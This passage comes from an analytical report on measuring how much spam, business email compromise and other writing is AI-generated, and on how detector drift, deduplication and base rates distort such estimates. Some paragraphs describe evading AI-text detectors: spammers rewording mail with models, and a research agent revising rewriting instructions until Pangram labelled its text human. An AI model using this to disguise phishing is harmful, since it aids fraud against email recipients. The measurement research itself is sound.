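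Templates of unequal size increase the standard error further. The effective number of independent messages is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the templates' shares of the collection. If one template accounts for 500 of the 1,000 emails and 50 others for ten each, the effective number is about 4 and the standard error is 25 points. A larger collection doesn't help if one mailing dominates it. The group that KnowBe4 tracks sent 28% of its 28,491 emails in one campaign, and if those emails shared a template, the effective number for the whole set would be less than 13.

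Deleting exact duplicates solves only part of this. If a fraudster has a chatbot reword an invoice email 20 times, the 20 emails all differ but reflect a single decision to use a chatbot. Analysts can instead group messages by campaign and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between campaigns. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026), a study of punctuation in press releases from members of the US Congress, similarly accounts for repeated releases from the same office.

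Copies also distort the measured false positive rate. Those ten wrongly flagged emails among the 500 old ones might all be copies of one template. If so, the 2% rate is too high for current mail if spammers have stopped using that template, and too low if they now send it more often.

### Estimating the mixture directly

Another method estimates the share of AI text in a collection without labelling individual messages. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treat the collection as a mixture of human and AI text and find the proportions that best explain how often certain words appear. They developed the method for peer reviews, which are researchers' assessments of papers submitted to a conference.

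The AI-written share can be estimated from how often a single word appears. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1% of human-written sentences and 11% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 3% of the sentences in a new collection, the AI-written share is (3 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 20%. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, with the word as a very weak detector that has a detection rate of 11% and a false-positive rate of 1%. An estimate from one word is noisy, so Liang and colleagues combined all the adjectives in the reviews except technical terms.

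They took reviews from before ChatGPT as their human text. For the AI text, they gave a language model research papers and the instructions that human reviewers had received, and had it write reviews. In each set they counted the fraction of sentences that contained each adjective. They then looked for the share p that maximizes

Σ log[(1 − p)H(x) + pA(x)]

where the sum runs over every sentence x in the new collection. H(x) is the probability of finding that combination of adjectives in a human-written sentence. To compute it, the program multiplies the human frequencies of the adjectives that are present by one minus the frequencies of those that are absent. A(x) is the same product with the AI frequencies. A sentence with no revealing adjectives has little effect on the total, whereas a detector would have to label it one way or the other.

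To check the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions, from 0% to 25% AI. The estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the truth, even for conferences whose reviews were not used to calculate the word frequencies. The best of three detectors they tried on the same task was off by as much as 11.2 points. Reviews that ChatGPT had only proofread barely raised the estimate, but reviews it had expanded from a human outline counted almost fully as AI-written. The method therefore measures something close to the AI-written share as defined for email.

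The estimate for real reviews at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% afterwards. It reached 16.9% at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, while reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant rise. Because these are shares of sentences, an estimate of 10.6% could mean that a model wrote about a tenth of the reviews in full or about a tenth of every review, and word frequencies alone aren't enough to tell which.

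This method is better suited to peer review than to crime, because the instructions to reviewers are known and can be used as prompts, while nobody knows what prompts fraudsters write. Liang and colleagues found that their estimates stayed accurate when the test reviews came from a different prompt. Holzwarth and colleagues are less confident in the method, because two research groups that applied it to the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 got 18% and 35%. That twofold disagreement is probably a better guide to the uncertainty than the validation tests, which cover only prompts that the researchers thought to try.

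Copied messages would also distort the estimate, because the method treats each text as an independent draw. Suppose no spammer uses AI, but one human-written campaign contains the word "meticulous" and makes up 5% of the mail. The word's frequency rises from 1% to about 6%, and the one-word estimate rises from zero to about 50%. Using hundreds of adjectives would reduce the error but not remove it, because every copy in a large mailing contains the same adjectives.

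### AI use in ordinary writing

For *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 687,241 consumer complaints sent to a US financial regulator, 537,413 corporate press releases and about 300 million job postings. To apply the method, they fitted the word frequencies to older text of each kind, then estimated the share from samples of up to 2,000 documents a month.

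| Kind of text | Before ChatGPT | During 2023 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 1.5% | 15.3% (August) | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Press releases on Newswire | about 2–3% | 24.3% (December) | 23.8% (September 2024) |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | about 2–3% | 16.4% (December) | 16.5% (September 2024) |
| Job postings by small firms | 0–2% | 6–10% (July) | about 5–10% (October 2023) |

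In press releases from United Nations country teams, the estimated AI-written share rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024. For all job postings, including those from large firms, the estimate was only 3% to 4%. Like the peer-review figures, the study's figures are shares of sentences, though its summary describes them as shares of complaints and press releases.

By 2024, models wrote or substantially rewrote an estimated 18% of the sentences in people's complaints about their banks. A similar share in scam emails would not suggest that criminals were unusually heavy users of AI.

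Liang and colleagues suggest reading their results as a lower bound, because the method misses AI text that people have heavily edited and text from models that imitate human writing well. That reading is reasonable for the larger figures but less secure for the 3% to 4% of all job postings, since estimates from before ChatGPT were already as high as 2% in some categories and errors in the validation tests reached 3.3 points.

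The estimated share for complaints also varied widely by state, from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas, with California and New York both near 17%. Liang and colleagues say the extremes could be noise from smaller samples. But Arkansas supplied 7,376 complaints, and if those were independent, ordinary sampling error would be only about half a percentage point. Noise could explain the gap only if the method were less precise than that, or if many complaints were copied from the same form letter.

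Most of the growth came in 2023, and the estimates then leveled off. People may have stopped adopting the technology, or newer models and more careful users may have made AI text harder to recognize. Liang and colleagues raise both possibilities, and word frequencies can't distinguish between them.

Newer data cast doubt on a general plateau. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* reports that the share of congressional press releases with at least one unspaced em-dash rose from about 13% to 24.8%. The frequency of the dash more than doubled in 2025 after four stable years. If human habits had not changed, the lower-bound argument would imply that AI helped write at least 12% of the releases, but the study notes that staff turnover after the 2024 election could explain part of the rise. Other kinds of formal writing have changed less. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes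 informal analyses that found signs of AI in earnings-call remarks and federal court opinions but little in companies' filings with the US securities regulator.

The most recent large estimate is for scientific papers. Holzwarth and colleagues examined 1,194,287 biomedical papers and a list of 379 words that became more common after ChatGPT. They used each word's frequency before 2023 to project how often it would have appeared without AI. By December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against a projected 33%. That word alone gives a simple lower bound of 17% on the AI-assisted share, and a tighter one of 25%. They then counted papers that contained any word from a larger group, chosen so that nearly every AI-assisted paper would include at least one. The detection rate is then close to 100%, and the lower bound is close to the actual share. For full papers, the estimate was 52%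 in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025.

Other estimates for scientific writing are much lower. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the mixture method on 1,121,912 papers and preprints. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reports their result for computer science as up to 22% by September 2024, and its own estimate is that around 10% of all papers published in 2024 show signs of AI. The collections cover different fields, and the definitions also differ. The 89% figure counts a paper if a model was used on any part of it.

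The length of the text matters for the same reason. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 54% of whole Methods sections from December 2025 involved AI, but only 32% of random 255-word extracts from those sections did. In a longer text, the writer is more likely to have used a model at some point, and the model is more likely to have left a telltale word. Many phishing emails are far shorter than 255 words, so counting telltale words could miss much of the AI-written text in them, even if the method works on research papers.

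## The Barracuda, Columbia and Chicago study

Barracuda's estimates of AI use in spam and business email compromise (BEC) come from a study with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) analyzed mail Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025. It estimated that language models were generating at least about 51% of spam and 14% of BEC by the end of that period.

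The researchers describe their paper, which the ACM Internet Measurement Conference accepted, as the first large-scale measurement of AI-generated attacks in real email. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) quotes one of them, Columbia professor Asaf Cidon, calling almost all earlier research on the subject "extremely anecdotal and speculative".

### The pre-ChatGPT baseline

The first ten months of the 39-month collection predate ChatGPT, so Hao and colleagues could use that mail to measure false positives.

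The false-positive rate on this baseline is a better guide to errors on the later mail than a rate from a public benchmark, because both sets of emails came from the same company's systems. For example, if the detector mistakes formal, forged bank emails for AI writing, the error will show up in the baseline but might not in a test on essays or restaurant reviews.

Old mail also helps show how strongly a suspicious phrase points to AI. Mimecast, another email-security company, attributes one BEC email to AI and lists "I hope this message finds you well" among the indicators. People used that greeting long before chatbots did. Suppose it appeared in 4% of BEC emails before ChatGPT and 8% afterwards. About half of the later emails containing it would then be expected even without AI, so the greeting alone would be poor evidence that AI wrote any one of them.

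The ten-month baseline contains no mail from December or January. If the detector mistakes human-written Christmas offers for AI text, it could therefore show a false rise in AI-written mail every December. The headline figures avoid this problem because they describe April 2025, and the baseline includes April 2022.

Language models existed before ChatGPT, so a few of the baseline emails could have been written by AI. That would make the estimate too low, if anything, because the researchers would count correct labels on those emails as mistakes, overstate the false-positive rate and subtract too much.

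Training and testing a detector on the same old emails would cause an error in the other direction. According to Shein, the researchers trained a model on pre-ChatGPT spam, and a classifier usually does better on emails it has already seen. Randomly splitting the emails into training and test sets, the usual precaution, doesn't work well for spam because many emails are copies of the same template. If a template has 40 copies, an even split will put about 20 in each set, and the classifier will have seen nearly every word of the test copies. The measured false-positive rate will then be lower than the rate on unfamiliar human spam. Splitting the baseline by campaign would prevent this, and splitting it by date, such as training on February to June and testing on July to November, would reduce it.

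### Three detectors and one conservative figure

Hao and colleagues ran three existing detection methods on the emails. They calibrated each one against the baseline and against what they describe as a diverse set of emails, which they generated with language models.

All three methods indicated that attackers had increasingly used language models since ChatGPT's release, especially for spam, so a quirk of one detector is unlikely to explain the rise. The agreement does less to rule out problems that would affect all three, such as a change in how human spammers write, because the researchers calibrated every detector on the same set of older emails.

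The researchers used the most precise detector for their headline figure. Precision is the fraction of flagged emails that are AI-written, and a detector can achieve high precision by flagging only the clearest cases. Suppose AI wrote 600 of 1,000 spam emails. A strict detector correctly flags 500 of them and wrongly flags 10 human-written ones, so its precision is 98% and its flag rate is 51%. A looser detector correctly flags 570 and wrongly flags 60, for a precision of 90% and a flag rate of 63%. The strict detector is the better choice for a claim that begins with "at least" because its flag rate is below the true share of 60%, while the looser detector's is above it.

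A detector can be less precise on BEC than on spam, even with the same error rates, because a larger share of BEC emails are written by humans. The cautious detector in the example catches 83% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 2.5% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 140 of 1,000 BEC emails, the detector would correctly flag about 117 and wrongly flag about 21, so its precision would be about 84%, compared with 98% on spam.

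Barracuda and Columbia don't name the three detectors in their public accounts of the study or give their thresholds or error rates. In their abstract, Hao and colleagues call the methods state-of-the-art but don't name them or give error rates either. Readers of these summaries therefore can't tell how much an error in the false-positive rate could change the results. If 51% and 14% were raw flag rates and the true false-positive rate were 5%, the lower bounds on the AI-written share would be 48% for spam and 9% for BEC, with the BEC figure falling by about a third.

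The summaries also give final shares from only one of the three detectors, though results from the other two would help readers judge the uncertainty. If all three estimates of the AI-written share of spam fell between 50% and 60% after correction for the detectors' errors, the headline figure would be much more secure than if they ranged from 50% to 90%.

Cidon told Shein that the team was pleasantly surprised that it could accurately estimate how much criminals use AI in spam. The abstract gives the share only as a lower bound, which is a more modest claim.

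### How the shares changed over time

Barracuda describes the increase as steady, but Greenberg describes a less even rise for spam in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*. The AI-written share of spam rose continually from November 2022 to early 2024, jumped in March 2024, and fluctuated from July 2024 onward. For business email compromise (BEC), Greenberg describes a spike to just over 10% in July 2023, well below the share that spam later reached.

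The jump in spam came 16 months after ChatGPT's release. By then, Liang and colleagues found, the AI-written share of ordinary consumer complaints had nearly stopped growing, so spammers don't seem to have simply followed the general public in taking up AI.

One possible explanation is that a few large senders account for much of the spam. If thousands of senders independently started using chatbots, the AI-written share would usually rise smoothly. But if one sender produces 20% of all spam and switches to a language model, the share can jump by 20 percentage points in a month, then drop when that sender pauses. The later ups and downs fit this explanation, but they could also come from changes in the language models or in the mail that Barracuda's systems caught. Counting campaigns would help distinguish these possibilities.

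The BEC spike could even come from a single campaign. Suppose, hypothetically, that Barracuda detected 300 BEC emails in a month and the detector flagged 15 of them, or 5%. Another 20 flagged emails from one AI-written campaign would raise the rate to 11%. BEC emails are targeted, so the real monthly totals may also be small enough for one fraudster to affect the rate.

If the AI-written share of spam was still fluctuating, the April 2025 figure might be unusually high or low for that year. An average over several months, reported with the highest and lowest values, would be a better guide to the usual level. Barracuda's phrase "by April 2025" could lead readers to think the share would not fall below 51% again.

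### The gap between spam and BEC

The estimated share for spam is more than three times the share for BEC, possibly because criminals have less reason to use a chatbot for BEC. Cidon told Columbia Magazine (*The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here's How to Get Ready*, 2026) that BEC criminals often break into a company's network first and study its reporting lines, finances and current deals. After all that work, a fraudster saves little time by having a chatbot write a short payment request, and much less than a spammer who needs hundreds of versions of an advertisement.

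Greenberg suggests instead that impersonation may still need human involvement. That may be true, but the gap alone doesn't show that language models are bad at BEC, since fraudsters might write these emails themselves because it is easy.

In the same interview, Cidon was discussing faked voices and video when he said that criminals typically use new technologies first in expensive attacks, where the possible reward justifies the investment. The study found the opposite for text, perhaps because chatbot text costs so little that even a spammer who earns almost nothing per message can afford it.

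Part of the gap could also come from the detector, since short emails give it less text to analyze. If it caught 90% of AI-written spam and made no false positives, 57% of spam would be AI-written. For BEC to have the same share, the detector would have to catch only about 25% of AI-written BEC emails. That would be a very low rate for a recent commercial detector, although nobody has published a comparable test on real BEC. If it caught 50%, the BEC share would be 28%, still about half the share for spam.

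Some fraudsters may also use AI only after the victim replies, which a study that looks only at opening emails would miss. Help Net Security reports that 18% of malicious emails identified in 2025 were conversational attacks, which ask for a reply or a routine business action instead of relying on a link or attachment. A fraudster might type a one-line opening such as "Are you at your desk?" himself and use a chatbot only when he needs a longer explanation.

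Barracuda's filters could distort the comparison too. The company says that fewer errors and more formal language likely help malicious emails get past detection systems. If so, the mail its filters caught contains too few AI-written emails, and Barracuda can't treat it as a fair sample of what criminals send. The bias could run the other way if the filters were more likely to flag chatbot text.

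### What the flagged emails look like

The emails that the detector labelled AI-written differed from the rest in formality, linguistic sophistication and grammar, but not significantly in urgency.

The result on formality is partly circular. AI-text detectors tend to react to formal, error-free writing, so the emails they flag will usually be more formal and contain fewer errors than the rest. Even if no spammer used AI, a detector might flag the most polished 2% of spam, and comparing that 2% with the rest would show that "AI-generated" spam was more polished.

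Comparing all the spam from April 2022 with all the spam from April 2025, whether or not the detector flagged it, would avoid this problem. If language models had rewritten half of the later spam in better English, the average number of errors per email should have dropped. A drop could have other causes, such as better grammar checkers, but it would still be evidence that doesn't depend on the detector's labels.

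The result on urgency is less vulnerable to this objection, provided that the detectors don't react to urgency. It fits Barracuda's conclusion that attackers mainly use AI to refine their emails, since a chatbot that corrects "you must to pay in 24 hour" will keep the deadline. But it would also fit a spammer who asked a chatbot to write the whole email, since the chatbot has learned from text written by people and may well add a deadline. The similarity in urgency shows that the emails' tactics had not changed much, but not whether a person or a chatbot wrote the first draft.

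If Barracuda is right about refinement, its headline claim that most spam was "generated by AI rather than a human" needs qualification, because a refined email usually began with a human draft. The detector may also have flagged emails in which a model only fixed the grammar. Suppose models wrote or rewrote 400 of 1,000 spam emails and corrected a few errors in another 200. If the detector flagged 90% of the 400, 75% of the 200 and none of the rest, it would flag 51% of the emails, although models wrote or rewrote only 40%.

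The baseline can't reveal this error, because almost nobody proofread spam with a chatbot in 2022. A detector could have a false-positive rate near zero on old spam and still flag most emails that a chatbot had lightly corrected. The researchers could measure this by having a language model correct a sample of old spam without rewriting it, then checking how many of the corrected emails each detector flagged. Without such a test, 51% is a safer lower bound on the share of spam that a model wrote or edited than on the share that a model wrote.

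### Why spammers reword their emails

Hao and colleagues also found evidence that attackers use language models to produce several versions of the same email. Barracuda's examples include two spam emails that seem to be reworded versions of each other. The company says attackers "appear to be" testing which wording better bypasses defenses and gets more people to click, and compares this to A/B testing in marketing.

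In an A/B test, a marketer sends two versions of a message to randomly chosen groups, counts the responses to each, and uses the better version from then on. Some of the publicity about the study presents this as an established fact. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) lists it among the key findings but omits Barracuda's "appear to be".

A simpler explanation is that spammers reword emails to keep filters from recognizing them. Once a filter has identified a spam email, it can block every copy with the same text. Rewording each copy makes that harder, and the spammer doesn't need to know which version people liked best. Hao, the paper's lead author, seems closer to this view. He told Shein that attackers were primarily using AI "to evade spam filters and to reduce grammatical errors and typos".

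Attackers also vary other parts of their messages, possibly for the same reason. Help Net Security reports that malicious files often have unique hashes, the digital fingerprints security programs use to recognize files, even when the files do the same thing. This variation makes blocklists less useful, which would explain it without assuming that attackers are testing which versions recipients prefer.

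Spammers could also reword emails long before ChatGPT. A template with ten slots and three synonyms for each slot gives 59,049 versions, which a short program can generate. A language model can change the sentences more thoroughly, but the purpose may be the same.

A useful A/B test needs many copies of each version. Suppose 0.3% of recipients fall for version A and 0.45% for version B. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a spammer would need to send about 26,000 copies of each. If the rates were 3% and 4.5%, about 2,500 copies of each would be enough. Large spammers can send that many, but they would learn little from testing thousands of versions on only a few people each.

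The number of recipients per version would therefore help distinguish the two explanations. Testing should produce a few versions with many recipients each, then a shift toward the most successful one, whereas evasion should produce many versions with few recipients each and no lasting favorite. Separate tracking links for each version would also suggest testing, although spammers may track individual recipients for other reasons. Two similar emails aren't enough to show which explanation is right, and the explanations can overlap, since a spammer might send a few versions to his own accounts to see which one a filter lets through.

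The similar emails might come from different people. If two spammers copied the same old template and separately asked a chatbot to improve it, the results would look like two versions from one campaign. Matching links or sending servers would make a single source more likely.

On the evidence Barracuda has published, evasion is the better explanation, because spammers only need to know that filters look for repeated text. For testing, they would have to record responses and act on the results, and a collection of detected emails doesn't show who clicked.

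Rewording can also inflate the AI-written share when researchers delete duplicates. Suppose ten spammers each send 100 identical copies of a human-written email, and an eleventh sends 100 versions of one email, each worded differently by a language model. AI wrote 100 of the 1,100 messages, or 9%. If the researchers delete exact duplicates, they keep ten human-written emails and all 100 AI-written ones, and the AI-written share rises to 91%. Counting each group of near-copies once would bring the share back to 9%, because one of the eleven campaigns used AI.

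Whether this affected the 51% depends on how Hao and colleagues cleaned the data, which they don't explain in the abstract. They describe a corpus of hundreds of thousands of emails there, while Cidon told Columbia Magazine that the team had analyzed millions. Both numbers could be right if the team started with millions and removed most of them during cleaning. If many of the removed emails were exact copies, the deduplication rule could have changed the result substantially.

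### How far the figures apply

Barracuda says that AI probably wrote most of the email in the average junk folder. The study supports that claim only for folders that resemble its own collection. Barracuda sells email protection to organizations, whose spam may differ from the spam in free personal accounts. CybersecAsia's *Fraudsters and cybercriminals tap AI for more sophisticated spam and BEC attacks* (2025) similarly called the study a limited analysis and noted that the data came from a single source.

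The researchers would have had difficulty getting a broader collection. Cidon told Columbia Magazine that large technology companies and their customers own most of the relevant data, and that there is no central source of information on cybercrime trends. The result still describes only one company's mail. Running the same detectors with the same thresholds on a second company's mail would show how much the share of messages classified as AI-written depends on the customers.

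Most recipients in the collection were in countries where English is widely spoken. Barracuda suggests that AI helps attackers whose native language differs from their targets', and English-speaking countries may receive unusually large amounts of mail from such attackers. If so, the AI-written share might be lower in a country where local criminals send most of the spam in their own language. But it might be higher in a country whose language few foreign spammers could write before chatbots. The study doesn't show which is more common.

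Barracuda's heading "AI helps to swamp inboxes with spam" also implies that AI has increased the amount of spam, but the AI-written share can't show whether it has. Suppose an organization used to receive 100 spam emails a day, all written by people. If AI replaced some of the human writing, the organization might still receive 100, with 51 of them written by AI. If AI added to the human-written spam, the organization might receive the original 100 plus 104 AI-written emails. The AI-written share would again be 51%, but the total would have roughly doubled.

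Barracuda (2026) pointed readers to an *MIT Technology Review* article that used the April 2025 results, and Cidon gave no newer figure for the AI-written share in his February 2026 interview with Columbia Magazine. He said the team had found no evidence of entirely new forms of AI trickery as of spring 2025, but suspected that criminals might have begun to use them since.

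## How estimates go wrong as models and writing change

Hao and colleagues calibrated their detectors partly on email from 2022 and ran them on email from as late as April 2025. That works only if the detectors' error rates stay the same. Those rates can shift when the texts being classified change over time, which is called drift. Drift can change an estimate even when criminals use AI as much as before.

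Suppose models write 40% of a firm's spam every year. At the start, the firm measures its detector's detection rate as 90% and its false-positive rate as 2%. It then keeps using those figures to correct the share of spam the detector flags. The table shows the AI-written share the firm would report if the detector's true rates changed without its knowledge.

| Actual detection rate | Actual false-positive rate | Flag rate | Share after the old correction |
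|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| 60% | 5% | 27% | 28% |
| 90% | 10% | 42% | 45% |
| 60% | 22% | 37% | 40% |

The firm would report a 12-point fall in AI use with the rates in the second row, and a 5-point rise with those in the third. In the last row, the estimate is still right because the errors cancel, even though the detector now misses 40% of the AI-written emails and wrongly flags more than a fifth of the human-written ones. Stable estimates are therefore weak evidence that a detector still works.

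If t₀ and f₀ are the old detection and false-positive rates and t₁ and f₁ the current ones, the error in the estimated share p is

[p(t₁ − t₀) + (1 − p)(f₁ − f₀)] / (t₀ − f₀)

A change in the detection rate therefore matters most for high shares, and a change in the false-positive rate for low ones.

### New language models

A detector trained on one model's writing can fail to detect the next model's, which lowers the estimated share of AI-written text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released the models between June 2023 and August 2026. The researchers trained classifiers on rewrites by a company's earlier models and tested them on rewrites by its next one, using thresholds that wrongly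 flagged 1% of human abstracts.

For 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors in the study, the classifiers caught at least 85% of the rewrites. But they caught only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from August 2026. Detection dropped sharply at these two releases rather than declining steadily over time. These were also the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their nearest predecessor.

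Commercial detectors have the same weakness between updates. The version of Pangram that Nakajima and Mizuno tested in September 2026 missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, while wrongly flagging one of 5,000 human abstracts. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) found that when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram labelled only 34% of the model's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted. The rate rose significantly after Pangram updated its detector in May. Pangram had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text before the update, and Ren and colleagues suggest that text length or their prompt might explain the difference. If a prompt can matter that much, a detection rate measured with a researcher's prompt may differ greatly from the rate on a fraudster's emails.

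Newer models are not always harder to detect. *LLMTrace* (2025) found no such trend in its tests and concluded that detection depended on whether the detector's training data covered the model. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of Pangram, which caught 97% of fully AI-written texts from 24 collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did equally well when simply asked to judge each text. On 200 stories from after the detectors were trained, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram, and the texts averaged 751 words, much longer than most phishing emails. Still, the result suggests that developers can correct this kind of drift, so the worst errors come between a model's release and the detector's next update.

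A detector's detection rate on AI-written spam is an average over the models that senders use. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the text from older models and 4% of the text from a new one. If 30% of the AI-written spam comes from the new model, the detector catches 68% overall. The estimated share of spam written by AI would fall as spammers switched to the new model, possibly long after its release, since a spammer has little reason to replace a model that still works.

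An update to the detector then causes the opposite error. If the share of AI-written mail that a firm's detector catches jumps from 68% to 95%, the share of all mail it flags will jump too, and readers may mistake this for a surge in AI use. Rescoring older mail with the new version would show whether the surge was real.

### Edited and disguised text

Senders can also lower the detection rate by editing a model's text, by hand or with a humanizer. Ren and colleagues had an AI agent write instructions for rewording AI text, test the results with Pangram, and revise the instructions until the text passed as human. Pangram's detection rate fell from 96% to 27%. The researchers also retrained a detector of their own on the reworded text and let the agent try again. In the last of three rounds, the retrained detector caught 49%.

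All of that text was scientific abstracts, and the agent could see the detector's verdicts, which a fraudster would have to buy.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 56 studies of phishing text written by language models. In several of them, a model rewords an email to make it harder to detect. These are researchers' demonstrations, so they show that the technique is available but not how many criminals use it.

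Detectors catch less AI text when the model does less of the writing, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram caught 97% and GPTZero 84% of the abstracts that a model wrote from a paper's full text, but both caught a far smaller share of the lightly edited abstracts. If fraudsters who used to request whole emails start writing drafts and having a chatbot rewrite them, the flag rate will fall even though the AI-written share, which includes substantial rewrites, stays the same.

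Estimates can also become too high if fraudsters who used to write unaided start using a chatbot to fix their grammar, since a detector may flag those emails too. Detectors and tests differ in how much editing they allow before they count a text as AI writing. One collection that Desai and colleagues used counts texts as AI prose after edits to a median of 2% of their words, while Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. If a vendor changed this threshold in an update, its detector would flag a different share of the same emails.

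### People who write like chatbots

If people adopt the style of language models, detectors will wrongly flag more human text, and estimates of the share written by AI will be too high. The best evidence that people are adopting this style comes from unscripted conversation, where they can't paste in a chatbot's answer.

In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analyzed 737,083 hours of podcasts. They compared the use of each word ChatGPT favors with a baseline built from other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its baseline 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common.

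They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found that word choice in unscripted speech had become more like that of models, but only "moderately and selectively", and much less than in writing. It could not rule out that models had merely amplified changes already under way.

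Even a moderate change in people's word use can distort an estimate based on word counts. Yakura and colleagues found that use of ChatGPT's favorite words typically peaked about 50% above the comparison. In the earlier one-word example, "meticulous" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI ones. If the human frequency rose by half, to 1.5%, the formula would give an AI-written share of 5% for text written entirely by people.

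A word's rise in use can also reverse. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" later fell to 15% below its comparison, after the public had come to know it as a chatbot word, while "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated. GPT-5 also uses "delve" much less than earlier models did. A detector that relied on a fixed list of words from 2023 would therefore miss more AI text as well as misjudge human text.

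Changes in how people write probably affect estimates for malicious email less than new models do, because a fraudster who copies an old template also copies its vocabulary. The rise in "delve" also varied by topic. It was clearest in podcasts on science, education and business, while sports podcasts showed a slight decline.

### New topics and templates

The subjects and templates of spam change even if nobody's style does, and this can push the estimate in either direction. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written advertisements and 11% of human-written bank notices. If the 2022 baseline was 90% advertisements and 10% notices, the false-positive rate was 2%. If human spammers in 2026 send equal numbers of each, the rate rises to 6%, even though neither the detector nor the emails of each kind have changed. A shift toward advertisements would lower the rate.

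Detectors can do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained detectors with one kind of text left out and then tested them on it, repeating this ten times. One detector scored well on AUROC, the ranking measure, but labelled most of the human texts AI-written once the researchers set a usable threshold. Adding more training data did not fully solve the problem.

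Email collections become dated. Pajola and colleagues reprint a 2005 message, taken from a standard collection, that offers a "Premium Vacation Package and Pentium PC Giveaway". They argue that a filter's success on phishing from 2005 is no evidence that it works on phishing sent after 2020. Likewise, a detector's false-positive rate on old email is no evidence of its rate on recent email.

Ren and colleagues measured how fast such errors can grow. They calibrated detection methods on scientific abstracts from 2010, as if chatbots had arrived that year, because nobody can be sure who wrote recent text. The mixture method that Liang and colleagues used for peer reviews estimated that AI wrote 2.3% of the sentences in the 2010 abstracts and 15.1% of those in the 2020 abstracts, though the true figure was essentially zero in both years. A classifier wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from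 2010 and 27% from 2020.

That is a rise of about 1.3 points a year for the mixture method. If false positives on malicious email had risen equally fast between 2022 and April 2025, Barracuda's lower bounds would fall by about 4 points, to 47% for spam and 10% for BEC. The correction could be larger, because spam may change faster than scientific writing, or smaller, because the better detectors may be less sensitive to such changes. Ren and colleagues applied their own classifier and a method designed to resist drift to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. Their classifier estimated a rise in AI use more than three times as large as the drift-resistant method did, while Pangram's estimate was close to that of the drift-resistant method.

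### Why the baseline cannot be renewed

The false-positive rate is hard to measure again on newer email, because when a detector flags an email from 2026, nobody knows whether a person wrote it.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the older abstracts, but flagged 14.9% and 8.9%, respectively, of those from 2023 to 2025. The increase could come from researchers using AI or from changes in human writing, and the flags alone can't show which. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of those in theology, which may reflect different habits or the detector's tendency to flag long, formal words.

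Researchers can't measure a detector's false-positive rate on new emails by discarding the ones it flags and calling the rest human, because the measured rate would always be zero. If they use a second detector to pick out the human texts, the result depends on that detector's mistakes too. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of 9,687 documents that Desai and colleagues trusted to be human-written, or 0.01%, but 0.5% of 812 new articles that Pangram had labelled human. Carbon may have made more mistakes on the newer articles, or Pangram may have missed some AI-written ones.

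Detectors can also recognize that a text is old. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to explain its verdicts on human texts, it cited a date from before language models in 9.5% of its explanations. A detector that used the year of a 2022 email this way would make few mistakes on the baseline but more on human email from 2026. This problem seems small for the best models. Changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 altered at most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts on the prose, about as many as changed when it was asked the same question twice.

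A useful detector's false-positive rate can't exceed its current flag rate. If a detector flags 3% of this year's phishing, it wrongly flags at most 3% of the human-written part. If it flags 50%, its false-positive rate could have drifted much higher.

### Recalibrating on new models

Researchers can recalibrate a detector by having each new language model rewrite emails from 2022 and measuring the share of rewrites it flags. In the second row of the table, this would show that the detection rate had dropped to 60%. Using that rate, the corrected estimate of the AI-written share would be 43%, even with the outdated false-positive rate of 2%. That is much closer to the true 40% than the 28% from the old correction. In the third row, where only the false-positive rate has changed, recalibrating on AI text would not change the estimate.

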